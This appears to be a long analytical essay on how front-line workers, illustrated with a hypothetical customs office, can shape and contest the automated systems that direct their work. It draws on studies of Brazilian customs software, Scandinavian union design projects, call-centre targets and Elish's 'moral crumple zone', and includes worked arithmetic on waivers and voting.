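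The researchers also listed everything inspectors took into account and asked which items would still matter after automation. Doubts about worn gauges would disappear, because the machine would take the measurements. The quick fix with sandpaper would disappear too, so the researchers expected the machine to order more repairs than people did. Making such a list costs much less than discovering the extra repairs in the first year's bills.

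The researchers report an early sign that their description of defects helped colleagues assess ways for a computer to recognise them, but they did not measure any effect on the plant's work. They call their results "overly descriptive and assumptive so far" and warn that the method took too long to suit short projects. The study is good evidence that fieldwork uncovers information that engineers need and don't have, though it doesn't show that the machine inspects parts better.

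### TimberSleuth and the analysts nobody could reach

*TimberSleuth* (Datta, Self and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that searches American import records for shipments of illegally harvested wood. The system ranks shipments by how rarely their details occur together, such as a product and a port that seldom appear in the same record. An analyst examines the top-ranked shipments and tells the system which ones are worth pursuing.

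The developers wanted to design the system with the customs analysts who would use it, but the analysts were too busy, and the sensitivity of the work effectively barred them from talking to the team. The developers instead consulted three experts from a conservation organisation, first one at a time and then together. The experts had worked with enforcement agencies for years. They gave explanations the top score of 5 for importance, so the system shows a ranked list of the pairs of details that look odd together.

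Three well-informed outsiders are much better than none, but they couldn't show the developers how an analyst spends a shift. Datta and colleagues believed that most checks were manual, but they had no access to the agency's tools. US customs was already using computers to score sea cargo for signs of terrorism. Timber checks may still have been manual, and an analyst could have quickly confirmed whether they were.

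The feedback screen is just as removed from the work. An analyst who finds a shipment suspicious can tick the pairs that explain why, and the system then ranks shipments with similar pairs higher. If she marks a shipment as harmless, the system slightly lowers the weight of every kind of pair in it. She can't mark a single pair as innocent, which is what the onion officer would need to do to record what he knows. A worker who receives mostly false alarms needs a way to record why something is normal at least as much as a way to record suspicion.

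The developers tested the system on real import records after changing some details to create artificial anomalies. It learned which anomalies were relevant faster than several standard methods did. But real timber smuggling may follow less regular patterns than the ones the developers planted.

They also checked whether the explanations pointed to the details they had changed. Among the top three pairs on each list, between 66% and 74% included at least one changed detail. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random list would have scored between 46% and 64%. Each record has eight details, which make 28 pairs. If two details are changed, 13 of the pairs (46%) include at least one of them, and if three are changed, 18 do (64%).

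Datta and colleagues had not run a formal user study and had no results from the field. They planned to give the system to enforcement agencies, whose analysts would be the first front-line workers to judge it.

### How Brazilian officers came to use SISAM

Brazil's customs service has gone furthest in practice. Its system, SISAM, has assessed import declarations since August 2014. For each item it estimates the chance of about 30 types of error, suggests what the correct entry might be, and explains its reasoning in ordinary language. Officers may ignore its recommendations.

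The main developer of the customs selection system, Jambeiro Filho, is himself a customs and tax auditor with a doctorate in artificial intelligence. *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina* (Jambeiro Filho, 2015) describes one way knowledge of the work shaped the model. A simple model adds the risk of the importer to the risk of the product. But once officers catch an importer misdeclaring a product, he tends to stop, though he may keep making other errors. The simple model would keep flagging that product, and officers would lose faith in a system that repeated such an obvious mistake. Jambeiro Filho developed a method that can learn how the two risks interact.

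SISAM also ignores an importer's own uninspected declarations when judging whether his behaviour is normal. Otherwise the system would come to treat an error as normal just because he kept repeating it, as Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero (2024) explain in *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies*. The same caution applies to the onions. If officers had always released loads with the channel without opening them, they would know only that the channel was common.

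The officers' influence is clearest in how they responded to the explanations. *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions* (Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho, 2018) reports that the first presentations of SISAM met more resistance than excitement, although tests had already shown that it worked. Attitudes changed once the system began to explain its suggestions. The officers also received training, which may account for part of the change. But their acceptance doesn't show that they judged the suggestions well, since people in the experiment with photographs of meals accepted wrong advice along with its explanation.

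The tests covered 624,517 items that officers had already inspected, of which just under 1% had the wrong tariff code. If officers had checked only the 1% of items that SISAM rated most suspicious, they would have caught 22% of these errors and found one in about every five items they checked. This is a strong result, but the tests left out goods that had gone through the green lane, because nobody knew what was in them.

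Figures from live use are harder to interpret. In April and May 2015, the customs service examined 7,201 declarations that officers had moved out of the green lane for a closer look. Officers had to give a reason for each move and write "SISAM" if the system had prompted it. They wrote "SISAM" in 32% of cases. Declarations were later corrected in 61% of the cases sent to the yellow lane, 75% of those sent to red and 85% of those sent to grey, the lane for suspected fraud. The average correction rate for the older rule-based selection was 30%.

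Officers with SISAM therefore seem to have chosen much better than the rules did, even though they chose from what the rules had left. However, any correction counted as a success, even a change in the name of a company's legal representative. The percentages also cover all the officers' choices, including the majority whose stated reason didn't mention SISAM. The service could have tested the system better by comparing the success rates of choices that mentioned SISAM and those that didn't. Jambeiro Filho attributes the result to officers using the system, not to the system alone.

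A survey built into the software adds little evidence. Officers said 3,844 times that SISAM had helped them, but nobody recorded how often they said it hadn't.

A second Brazilian system, ANIITA, draws on officers' knowledge more directly. It began in 2011 at a border post where officers had to consult at least seven systems to assess one declaration. ANIITA put the important information on one screen and let officers write their own risk rules, which a central database shares with colleagues across the country. It spread to almost every customs unit before the service made it compulsory, so officers evidently found it useful.

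Some users can write rules that apply nationwide immediately. This quickly spreads what one officer has learned about a new fraud, along with any mistakes she makes. Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho don't mention any test that a rule has to pass first.

### When experts disagree or are wrong

Much of what experienced workers believe about their work may be false. The restaurant inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb that sent them to the wrong kitchens, and the officials in Dakar undervalued expensive houses even in photographs. Cabour and colleagues cite a review that puts the human error rate in visual inspection at 20% to 30%. Their own experiment treated the judgements of two experienced inspectors as the correct answers, so it couldn't reveal any error both inspectors made.

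*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of developers building a system to help a large international organisation hire staff. The developers had intended to leave the hiring experts out and learn from the data alone, but the two groups ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Working with the system also made the experts reflect on how they judged candidates.

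One organisation's experience doesn't prove that every project needs experts, but SISAM supports the same conclusion. Jambeiro Filho stresses that nobody has to write selection rules for it, but it works partly because somebody who knew importers realised that they change their behaviour when they get caught.

Experts' beliefs can go into the system as claims to test. The onion officer claims that a load from this port is safe to release if it has a full-length channel. Her office has been unpacking these loads on the system's orders, so it can start by looking up what officers found. Careless searches may have made the loads look safer than they are, so the office should also have officers who haven't heard her claim fully unpack a random sample.

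If a share p of the loads is irregular, the chance of opening n of them and finding nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of loads is irregular, the chance that n loads in a row are all clean falls to about 5% when n is roughly 3/p. The exception for onions makes sense if fewer than 12.5% of loads are irregular, so 24 clean loads in a row would be good evidence for it. Unpacking them would take 60 hours, which the office will recover after skipping 24 pointless inspections.

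A belief can also be useful even if it is wrong as stated. Suppose the office opens 60 loads and finds undeclared goods in two. If the officer thought such loads never contained undeclared goods, she was wrong. But 2 in 60 is 3.3%, well below 12.5%. If the true share were 12.5%, the chance of finding two or fewer would be under 2%. The office should keep the exception and tell her about the two loads.

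Random inspections are much less useful for rare dangers. To show that fewer than one load in a thousand contains something deadly, the office would have to open about 3,000 and find nothing, and no office will open that many loads of onions. If an officer believes that a certain pattern means explosives, the office can add inspections on her word, because a mistake would only waste time. But it shouldn't cancel inspections for explosives because another officer believes that a pattern is safe.

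Disagreement between officers often means that a rule lacks a detail. If one officer calls the channel normal and another calls it suspicious, the first may work in summer, when onions need air, and the second in winter. The office can sample loads from both seasons. If the results differ, both officers were right about the loads they had seen, and the exception needs to specify the season.

Inspecting more loads won't settle some disagreements. Two officers may accept that 3.3% of the loads contain undeclared goods and still differ over whether to open them, because one cares more about the lost duty and the other about the farmer whose onions rot on the quay. How to weigh the two is a question of policy, as is how much small tax frauds matter.

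## Giving workers a share in decisions about the system

An office can ask its workers for everything they know and still make all the decisions about the system's goals, limits and withdrawal. Even if the developers use everything the onion officer has told them, she has no say in whether the office should spend its time on small tax frauds, how many inspections she can be assigned, or what would have to go wrong before the office switched the software off.

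Researchers often grade participation by how much influence it gives people. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which separates token consultation of citizens from delegated power. Suppose the customs office wants to lower its inspection threshold from 50 to 45, which would send officers more orders.

| Level of influence | What happens before the threshold changes |
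|---|---|
| Informed | Managers tell officers the date of the change |
| Consulted | Managers ask officers for their views, then decide |
| Shared decision | Managers and the officers' representatives have to agree |
| Delegated power | The officers' representatives set the threshold within a fixed budget |

More influence for workers isn't always better. The restaurant inspectors had nearly full control over their lists and used it to pass over kitchens that seem to have been dirtier. A customs administration also answers to taxpayers and traders, who have no say in what its officers decide. So people who answer to the public should keep the final decision on goals, though officers should have a voice in it. Officers have a much stronger claim to share in decisions about the pace and safety of their work, because they bear the consequences, and about stopping a system that has gone wrong,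 because they are often the first to notice.

### A union stops an automated planning system

Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian trade unions. In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a study of the computer systems that companies used to plan production. Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that researchers were to investigate and local branches to comment, but the branches couldn't apply the findings to their daily work. The union then reversed the roles. Members at four workplaces formed groups, chose their own problems and met for two or three hours at least twice a week, and researchers helped them.

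The best-known results were "data agreements", made in writing with employers. A 1975 national agreement required managers to tell union representatives about new computer systems, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect. Managers also had to give them all the documentation. Workers also elected representatives called "data shop stewards" to deal with computer questions.

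At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, the dispute was about automated orders. In 1974, the State Railways told the union that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed repair workers about how they did their jobs, broke the answers down into small steps, and combined them with a database of standard times from big companies. The computer then produced sequences such as getting two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position, and removing the cotter pin. Management had consulted the workers thoroughly, but it was using their answers to take the planning of the work away from them.

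In 1976, the union set up its own group of 14 people and asked researchers from DEMOS, a Swedish project on unions and computers, to check the timings. The researchers and the union soon agreed that the important question was whether the shop should plan its work this way at all, and that the timings were a side issue. Management's groups never had the important question on their agenda. Ehn calls the union's chances of influencing the planning through those groups "more or less illusory".

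The union demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until there was an agreement on its design and use. The national union backed the demand, and management officially accepted it. New planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a technician, proposed that teams should plan their own work and that every worker should learn every task. A technical specialist reviewed the proposals and made only minor adjustments.

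Ehn's team didn't evaluate the long-term results. Ehn cites a 1988 report on the railway that credits the union's ideas, the agreement and a real dialogue with management. A new managing director who largely shared the union's view of efficient work helped, so the workers were partly lucky. The case shows that the union gained influence by investigating the system independently and being able to halt it, after two years of seats in the project groups had achieved little. There is no evidence here that locomotives left the shop sooner or in better condition.

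### UTOPIA and the limits of designing your own tools

By 1980, some of these researchers had concluded that bargaining over finished systems came too late. Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, quotes a research programme which argued that unions should develop their own technology, because existing technology often left too little freedom to organise work as they wanted. The need was urgent in newspaper printing, where computers were eliminating many of the graphic workers' jobs, and in Britain and the United States the whole occupation seemed likely to disappear.

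The UTOPIA project ran from 1981 to 1986 and designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing pictures. The unions behind it represented about 120,000 workers in the five Nordic countries, but the project had only about 15 participants at a time. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues who took part, reports that five of the participants were union members.

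The researchers began by interviewing the graphic workers and drawing diagrams of how information moved through a newspaper. This went badly, because the workers couldn't tell from a diagram what it would be like to lay out a page. The group had more success when it visited newspapers, laboratories and suppliers together and then built mock-ups. These included a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer and slides that stood in for the screen. Workers used them to lay out pages, and moved cards around to try different ways of dividing the work. The mock-ups let the workers turn down a design before anyone had spent much money on it.

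In 1983, the project published a list of what workers should require from new systems, and unions used the list in bargaining. The project also worked with a state-owned supplier, Liber, on a commercial system called TIPS, and the newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out its image-processing part. Liber ran short of capital before TIPS was ready for the market and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. Graphic workers and journalists had competing claims to the new work, and Ehn feared that their unions' failure to cooperate might do more harm than the employers.

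Bødker and colleagues consider the experience and the methods more important results than the tool. They admit that work in the early 1980s "did not really become more 'rewarding'". By 2000, production had changed in the direction the unions had wanted, with strong support from top management, although the unions had become weaker. How much the earlier projects contributed to this is unclear. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries, but Sweden's strong unions may explain that even without UTOPIA.

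The graphic workers had real influence over the design, more than most workers have had since. But they couldn't keep the supplier in business or make newspapers buy the system. Few customs officers will design a system from scratch, so they would gain more from influence over which systems their administration buys and how it uses them.

### Ways to decide together

The future workshop, a method for groups, has three phases. In the first, participants list their complaints about the present arrangement. In the second, they imagine alternatives without worrying about cost or rules, and in the third, they turn the best ideas into a plan. Customs officers might complain that they spend whole days unpacking onions, imagine a schedule that lets them swap jobs, and plan a one-month trial with two teams.

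*Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996) describes a future workshop with Danish labour inspectors, who visit companies to check health and safety. Most employees of the Aarhus office attended for half a day, during their monthly staff meeting. The managers agreed to stay away because people are reluctant to criticise in front of them. Ten people, including managers, later spent three days trying out mock-ups and acting out new ways of organising the office. The managers got no extra time to speak. Afterwards, the researchers left a prototype in the office for two days so that everyone else could try it.

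Headquarters in Copenhagen then decided to buy PCs, although the researchers had been using different technology for their prototypes. The inspectors still influenced how they used the machines, but nobody at the workshop had authority over the purchase. A workshop also could not settle the main disagreement about goals. Management wanted efficient inspection, which it increasingly measured in numbers, while most inspectors cared more about the quality of inspection. Part of the disagreement was whether to issue companies with as many demands as possible or to work with them over a longer period.

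A future workshop suits people who know the present arrangement well. Statistical models are harder to criticise, because people tend to assume they must understand the mathematics first. Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic-strip storyboards to get round this in a study of software that ranks homeless people for scarce housing. The storyboards covered the main choices in building such a system, including its objective, data, model design and use. County workers, service providers and homeless people criticised all of these and suggested changes, without needing any knowledge of AI.

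A customs office could involve its officers in decisions about inspection software by using a storyboard on a few sheets of paper. In one panel, an analyst asks whether the software should look for lost tax or for dangerous goods. In the next, the analyst has only the records of past inspections to train it on. The last panel is blank, and an officer draws what happens on her shift. Even if the officer doesn't know what a random forest is, she can say that past inspections missed half of the irregular loads in the busy shed.

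WeBuildAI, a method that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, lets participants vote on an algorithm's decisions through models of their priorities. The researchers developed it with a charity that matches donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model, for example by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, the models ranked the recipients and the software combined the rankings. Lee and colleagues reported that the algorithm distributed the food better and that participants felt their models represented their beliefs. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites the project as evidence that repeated feedback can meaningfully shape a system.

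WeBuildAI combines the rankings by the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose the customs office has one free inspection slot and three loads waiting: tiles that look undervalued, toys that may contain a banned chemical, and onions that will rot if they wait. Five models each produce a ranking. Three represent revenue managers, who rank the tiles first, the toys second and the onions last. Two represent officers, who rank the toys first, the onions second and the tiles last. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

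| Load | Points from three managers | Points from two officers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Tiles | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Onions | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The toys win, although most of the models rank the tiles first. The Borda count favours options that everybody finds fairly important over those that divide people, which is attractive when the people who lose the vote have to carry out the result.

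But without the onions on the list, the tiles beat the toys by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind. Whoever draws up the list can change the winner. So can whoever decides how many models each group gets, since two more managers with the same ranking would put the tiles ahead by 10 points to 9 with the onions still on the list. At Örebro, too, the workers had seats in the groups, but the question that mattered most to them never came up. Voting on each allocation also doesn't give anyone a vote on whether to use the software.

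### How far recent projects go

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) applies the Scandinavian tradition to AI and describes five cases. The one closest to customs work concerns quality inspectors at the toy maker LEGO, who measure pieces to find production errors. In workshops, the researchers learned that many mistakes involved nearly symmetrical pieces, whose sides are hard to tell apart. They showed the inspectors several ways to guide the measuring, including augmented-reality glasses, which overlay instructions on what the wearer sees.

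The inspectors rejected the glasses and suggested ordinary computer displays instead. After some experiments, the team built a display into the surface of a table. When an inspector puts a piece down, the software recognises it and its position, and arrows show where to measure. Inspectors said they needed to consult manuals and supervisors less often. The software also recognised pieces much more easily on the table than in somebody's hand.

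The inspectors had a say only in the problem and the equipment. The researchers alone chose the AI methods, and Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the case has "no deep democracy aspects". The researchers struggled to get time with the inspectors because the factory was short of workers, and COVID-19 lockdowns disrupted the project. There was no long-term evaluation, so the case can't show whether the table was still useful a year later or whether the inspectors caught more faulty pieces.

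In another case, farmers got a weather-forecasting start-up to redraw its maps. The maps looked blurred because they showed probabilities, and farmers were likely to mistake the blur for poor forecasting. However, the company owns the weather stations in the farmers' fields and the data the stations collect. Students in a school project had more influence over the AI. They labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and their labels were used to train a language model. Labelling seems a good way for people without technical training to take part. Customs officers do something similar when they decide whether a load of onions with a channel counts as irregular.

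Elmqvist and colleagues chose cases that at least one of them knew well, and they say that they favour participation. They offer the cases as illustrations, and the cases do not test whether participation works.

Mushkani catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. The table shows the stages at which people took part, and many projects appear in more than one row.

| Stage | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
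| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

Mushkani included only projects whose public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, and left out those that merely collected opinions, so the catalogue can't show how common real influence is. Within the catalogue, participation seems to reach important decisions quite often, since people settle goals and limits when they define the problem and govern the system. Most of the projects are public or civic, and their participants are often citizens rather than employees.

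Other research is less encouraging. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review by Corbett and colleagues, who placed recent work on Arnstein's ladder and found that most of it informs or consults people without sharing control. They also cite Delgado and colleagues, who found that most participation comes after developers have made the main technical choices. Mushkani's catalogue doesn't contradict these findings, because it looked specifically for projects where participants had documented influence. Its low numbers for training and developing models are more informative, because they show that participants rarely had influence at those stages even in these projects.

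### What workers should get in writing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that involve people superficially, to gain their data or their apparent approval. Örebro's first project groups could have been used this way, because each included a union representative and management could have said that the workers had helped design ISA-KLAR. A sign of real influence is that workers can name a decision they changed or could have blocked, as LEGO's inspectors can with the glasses.

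The best protection is to write down, before the first workshop, which decisions workers can influence. The union at Örebro demanded that a project's instructions be negotiable before the work began. A customs office could agree that managers and officers decide together on the daily number of inspections and the list of waiver reasons, that officers advise on thresholds, and that the administration alone decides how to weigh lost tax against delay. Officers may dislike having no say in that last decision, but they will know about it before they commit their time.

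The time workers spend on a design project costs money. Even at Aarhus, where managers supported the project, it was sometimes hard to free participants from their normal work. A participant in workshops that Mushkani and colleagues held in Montréal said monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. If six customs officers each spend three hours a week on a project for ten weeks, that is 180 hours, enough to unpack 72 loads of onions. If the office doesn't plan for those hours, the officers will do the work in their breaks, or their colleagues will have to inspect their containers for them. The Örebro union wanted the investment in the new system to include the cost of the union's own investigation. That seems right, since software suppliers are also paid for their work.

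Paying people doesn't make them representative. The Aarhus researchers worked mostly with volunteers who were interested in technology, because they found it hard to turn volunteers down. The small group that received the first PCs also got training and attention from managers, and colleagues already saw it as powerful. The 20 participants in the Montréal workshops were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil society advocates. The participants argued that communities should be able to veto AI systems that affect them, but nobody had elected them to speak for those communities.

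Elected representatives have to answer to the people who chose them, while volunteers don't. Elections can still leave out a minority, so each kind of worker should elect someone. Secretaries at Aarhus feared for their jobs when inspectors began to type their own letters on the new PCs, but this fear showed mainly as individual frustration and never became a collective demand. By the end of the project, the secretaries no longer wrote letters for the inspectors. A representative of the secretaries could have raised their concern before the PCs arrived, and might also have warned that inspectors would file documents less carefully than the secretaries had, which could make the documents harder to find later.

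The secretaries' fear and the repair workers' experience point to the most serious objection, which is that an employer may use workers' knowledge to replace them. Mock-ups and workshops can increase this risk because they draw out that knowledge so well. The Örebro union responded by demanding that new systems not reduce the need for skilled repair staff and that managers not use the systems to measure individuals' work. An employer may be unwilling to promise that forever, but it can promise that for, say, three years, nobody will lose a job or a pay grade because of the project. If it won't, workers have good reason not to share what they know.

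A further difficulty in customs is that an officer who helps write the exception for onions learns exactly what a load must look like to escape inspection, and a drug gang would pay for that information. The office could show the full rule to only a few elected officers, record who has seen it, and keep opening some onion loads at random. The other officers could still discuss what the rule is for and how much work it causes.

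Workers also need a way to stop a pilot without waiting for a manager to admit a mistake. Suppose the office tries out a new version of its risk rules, and 22% of orders under the old version find an irregular consignment. The agreement could let the elected officers suspend the new version if its first 100 orders find 12 or fewer irregular consignments, since the chance of that is less than 1% if the new version is as good as the old one. They could also suspend it immediately if it puts anyone in danger. The old version would go on issuing orders in the meantime, so the office would still be checking for smuggled goods during a suspension.

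Officers who dislike the pilot could produce that result by searching carelessly, so a second team should reopen a small random sample of the containers reported as clean. The suspension should lapse after two weeks unless a reviewer from outside the office confirms it, so that neither side can win just by waiting.

Workers gain little from influencing a pilot if their influence ends at launch. Mushkani and colleagues propose keeping participants involved in maintaining a system. In Aarhus, for example, two inspectors with an official role in adapting the software kept improving it after the researchers left, working with a temporary programmer and using ideas from their colleagues. They understood the work because they still did it, but they struggled to fit both jobs into the day. A customs office could give two officers a day a week for this and have them report to the elected group every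 three months on waivers, random checks and complaints.

The agreement should also include the dates of those meetings. The Aarhus project relied on informal arrangements and trust between the researchers, the staff and the managers. When a new manager arrived from outside, that trust was missing, and Bødker concedes that clearer roles would have been better. A written agreement would also have applied to the new manager.

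## Blame, work targets and legal protection

A written agreement can give an officer the right to waive an inspection, but she may never use it because she would have to fill in a form, find a supervisor and answer questions later if she was wrong. If she opens the container as ordered and finds only tiles, nobody asks her to explain. Some staff at the Allegheny hotline ordered investigations they thought pointless because they believed they had already waived too many.

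A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues much the same about the software at his workplace. He was free to decline its recommendations, but in practice they worked like orders. His team usually accepted them, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. Once a recommendation had appeared, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

### What a waiver costs the officer

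Take the floor tiles again, with their 2.8% chance of an irregularity. Suppose the form and the supervisor's approval take ten minutes, and the office later opens one waived container in ten. If that container turns out to be irregular, the officer gets a reprimand, and she would work 3,000 minutes unpaid to avoid one. If p is the chance of an irregularity and g is the number of minutes the waiver saves her personally, then

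officer's gain = g − 10 − (p × 0.1 × 3,000) = g − 10 − 300p

office's gain = 60 − 10 − 1,200p = 50 − 1,200p

The value of g depends on how the office counts her work. Suppose she has to complete a fixed number of inspections a day. If a waived order doesn't count, she has to open another container instead, so g is 0. If it counts as a completed inspection, g is 60.

| Chance of an irregularity | Officer's gain if waived orders don't count | Officer's gain if they count | Office's gain |
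|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | −18 minutes | +42 minutes | +17 minutes |
| 10% | −40 minutes | +20 minutes | −70 minutes |

When waived orders don't count, the officer loses by every waiver, even if she is certain that the container is clean. A selfish officer would never use her right. When waived orders count in full, she gains from any waiver where the chance of an irregularity is below 16.7%, although the office gains only below 4.2%. (The earlier limit was 5%, but that left out the form.)

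An office could avoid both problems by crediting her for part of the hour. With these numbers, a credit of about 22 minutes would make her limit the same as the office's. Nobody can measure how much an officer dreads a reprimand, so no office could set the credit that precisely. It could start cautiously by crediting the five minutes for the check and the ten for the form.

Her third choice is to glance inside and tick "conform", which counts as an inspection and needs no form. If the office reopens only waived containers, this is also safer for her than an honest waiver, because nobody will check her work. The office should therefore reopen containers reported as clean at least as often as waived ones.

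### Counting overrides

Managers have good reason to count overrides, since a sudden rise may reveal a bad rule or a corrupt officer. But counting becomes a problem when officers believe a high count will be held against them.

In the hypothetical office, officers with good judgement waived 252 of 630 orders, or 40%, and saved about 60 hours. If a manager who knows nothing about these loads decides that a waiver rate above 20% looks suspicious, the officers stop at 126 waivers. For the rest of the period they skip the five-minute checks and carry out every order, so they save about 30 hours. The analysts also receive half as many objections to the price rule, and may conclude that the rule has improved.

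*Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that when organisations document an algorithm so that others can hold them to account, they may also change the work around it. In its example, employees who learn how attendance-monitoring software works may start "coffee badging", or badging in at the office briefly and then leaving, so that the record shows they came to work. Customs officers could similarly learn which waiver reasons attract no questions, and choose those.

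The manager should see the number of orders an officer waives together with the outcomes, because the count alone is very little to judge by. An officer who waives 40% of her orders and misses irregularities in 3% of those waived orders is doing better than a colleague who waives 10% and misses irregularities in a third of them.

### Speed targets in call centres

Call centres have measured their workers closely for decades, so they are a good place to study how targets affect workers who know a better way than the set procedure. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) reports on interviews with 34 workers in 2022 and early 2023. Twenty-two worked in Britain for the telecoms company BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance, and 12 worked for Teleperformance in Greece.

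At BT, software timed each call, the work after it and the wait before the worker was ready for the next one. It also scored workers on their "adherence" to their schedule. Nick (a pseudonym), an adviser, said his score fell if he took a ten o'clock break at 10:01. It also fell when a customer kept him on the line, even though he couldn't hang up.

A colleague, Rhys, knew nearly all the processes for nearly all the products, but he had to follow scripts that made his calls longer. The company also wanted short calls, so he had to either worsen his call times or break the rule on scripts. An organisation that gives workers conflicting instructions can blame them whichever one they follow.

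Another BT worker, Grace, described an older adviser who listened to the customer before starting the work. This made him slow, and the company eventually managed him out. He may have had other problems that Grace didn't know about, but his colleagues could easily conclude that careful work was risky. At Teleperformance in Greece, the measurements also affected workers' bonuses. Luca, who worked there, said "you are meant to please the system" rather than help the caller.

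Workers need time to object to an order and to do the checks that would justify objecting. One worker in Greece described having to take the next call while still writing up the last one. A right to dispute a script is of little use to someone working at that pace. Customs officers who have less time for inspections whenever traffic backs up face a similar problem.

Targets can isolate workers too. Managers at Teleperformance in Greece used performance data to compile league tables. One worker said the tables made people compete instead of feeling like a team. Another said workers hardly talked to each other, so they didn't know what their colleagues disliked about the job. A worker who thinks she is the only one with a problem is more likely to blame herself than the software, and she has no colleagues to back her if she disputes a rule.

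The interviewees didn't mainly blame the software, however. Several said that their experience depended on the supervisor, because a lenient one would ignore a late break that a micromanager would pursue. Dencik and colleagues conclude that researchers and lawmakers focus too much on the technology and too little on the business model and the people who use the technology. Their argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the software matters too. A supervisor can pursue a break that started at 10:01 only because the software recorded the minute.

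The study is good evidence of how targets can discourage judgement, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens. The researchers found their interviewees through unions, personal approaches and other interviewees, and many of those at BT were union members, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The study also didn't measure how often workers departed from scripts or whether customers benefited when they did.

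Warehouse workers face a similar difficulty when they want to dispute a number. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports that workers in large warehouses can't simply blame an unfair result on a system error. They have to plead with a manager, who checks whether an unusually low rate is an aberration but doesn't fully interpret the data. Workers turn to online communities to work out what the system is doing. The manager can excuse one bad shift, but that doesn't correct a rate that is wrong for everybody.

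### Answering for somebody else's decision

Some workers take the blame for decisions they had no power to change. Bank staff told Lee and colleagues about software that approves or refuses loans. One said that when the software refused a loan, customers asked her for the reason. Another had two customers in very similar situations. The software approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he was sorry.

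Two of the bankers described applicants who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster. The bankers thought the software had misjudged these people, but they had little opportunity to add the missing facts or correct the result. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers are still held accountable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to the software.

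Only five of the interviewees worked in finance, but front-line customs officers face a similar problem when a trader asks them why his onions are rotting.

Supervisors may be no better off. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of *Caught in the Loop* (Özdemir, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026), front-line supervisors are held accountable for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. This makes escalation less useful to an officer who disputes an order, because her supervisor would also get into trouble for agreeing with her.

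A BT supervisor told Dencik and colleagues about some of that pressure. Directors picked a new problem every month, general managers passed it down, and supervisors had to deal with it. If the month's problem is waivers, an officer will find it hard to get one approved, whatever is in the container.

Managers can also have reasonable objections to workers overriding the system. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that ignoring its output "breaks everything for everyone else." He could see how the tasks depended on one another, while the workers mostly saw their own. If a customs officer cancels an inspection, the control room may have to reassign a van and two colleagues. Showing her those consequences would be fairer than expecting her to guess them.

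### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed it and chose to use it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

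Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers accidentally blocked the flow of cooling water while clearing a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down and the backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let water drain out, and valves left closed after a test two days earlier kept the backup water from getting through. The operators misread the confusing signals, thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

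Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and nothing to show that the valves were closed. The filters had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Somebody had also told the workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners and saved money.

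Elish's second case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. If they then lose control, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so the failure can only be the crew's. Yet research had long shown that pilots' skills fade when automation does the flying, and that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency.

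A tight schedule can also make a customs officer appear to be at fault. Suppose she is allowed 60 minutes to inspect a load of onions that takes 150 minutes to unpack. She searches what she can and records the load as clean, and a week later the police find cigarettes that had been behind the last row of sacks. The fault appears to be hers because the system flagged the container correctly, the control room sent somebody, and the record shows a completed inspection.

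Elish herself gives a good counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had entered commands that triggered a software fault, but the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

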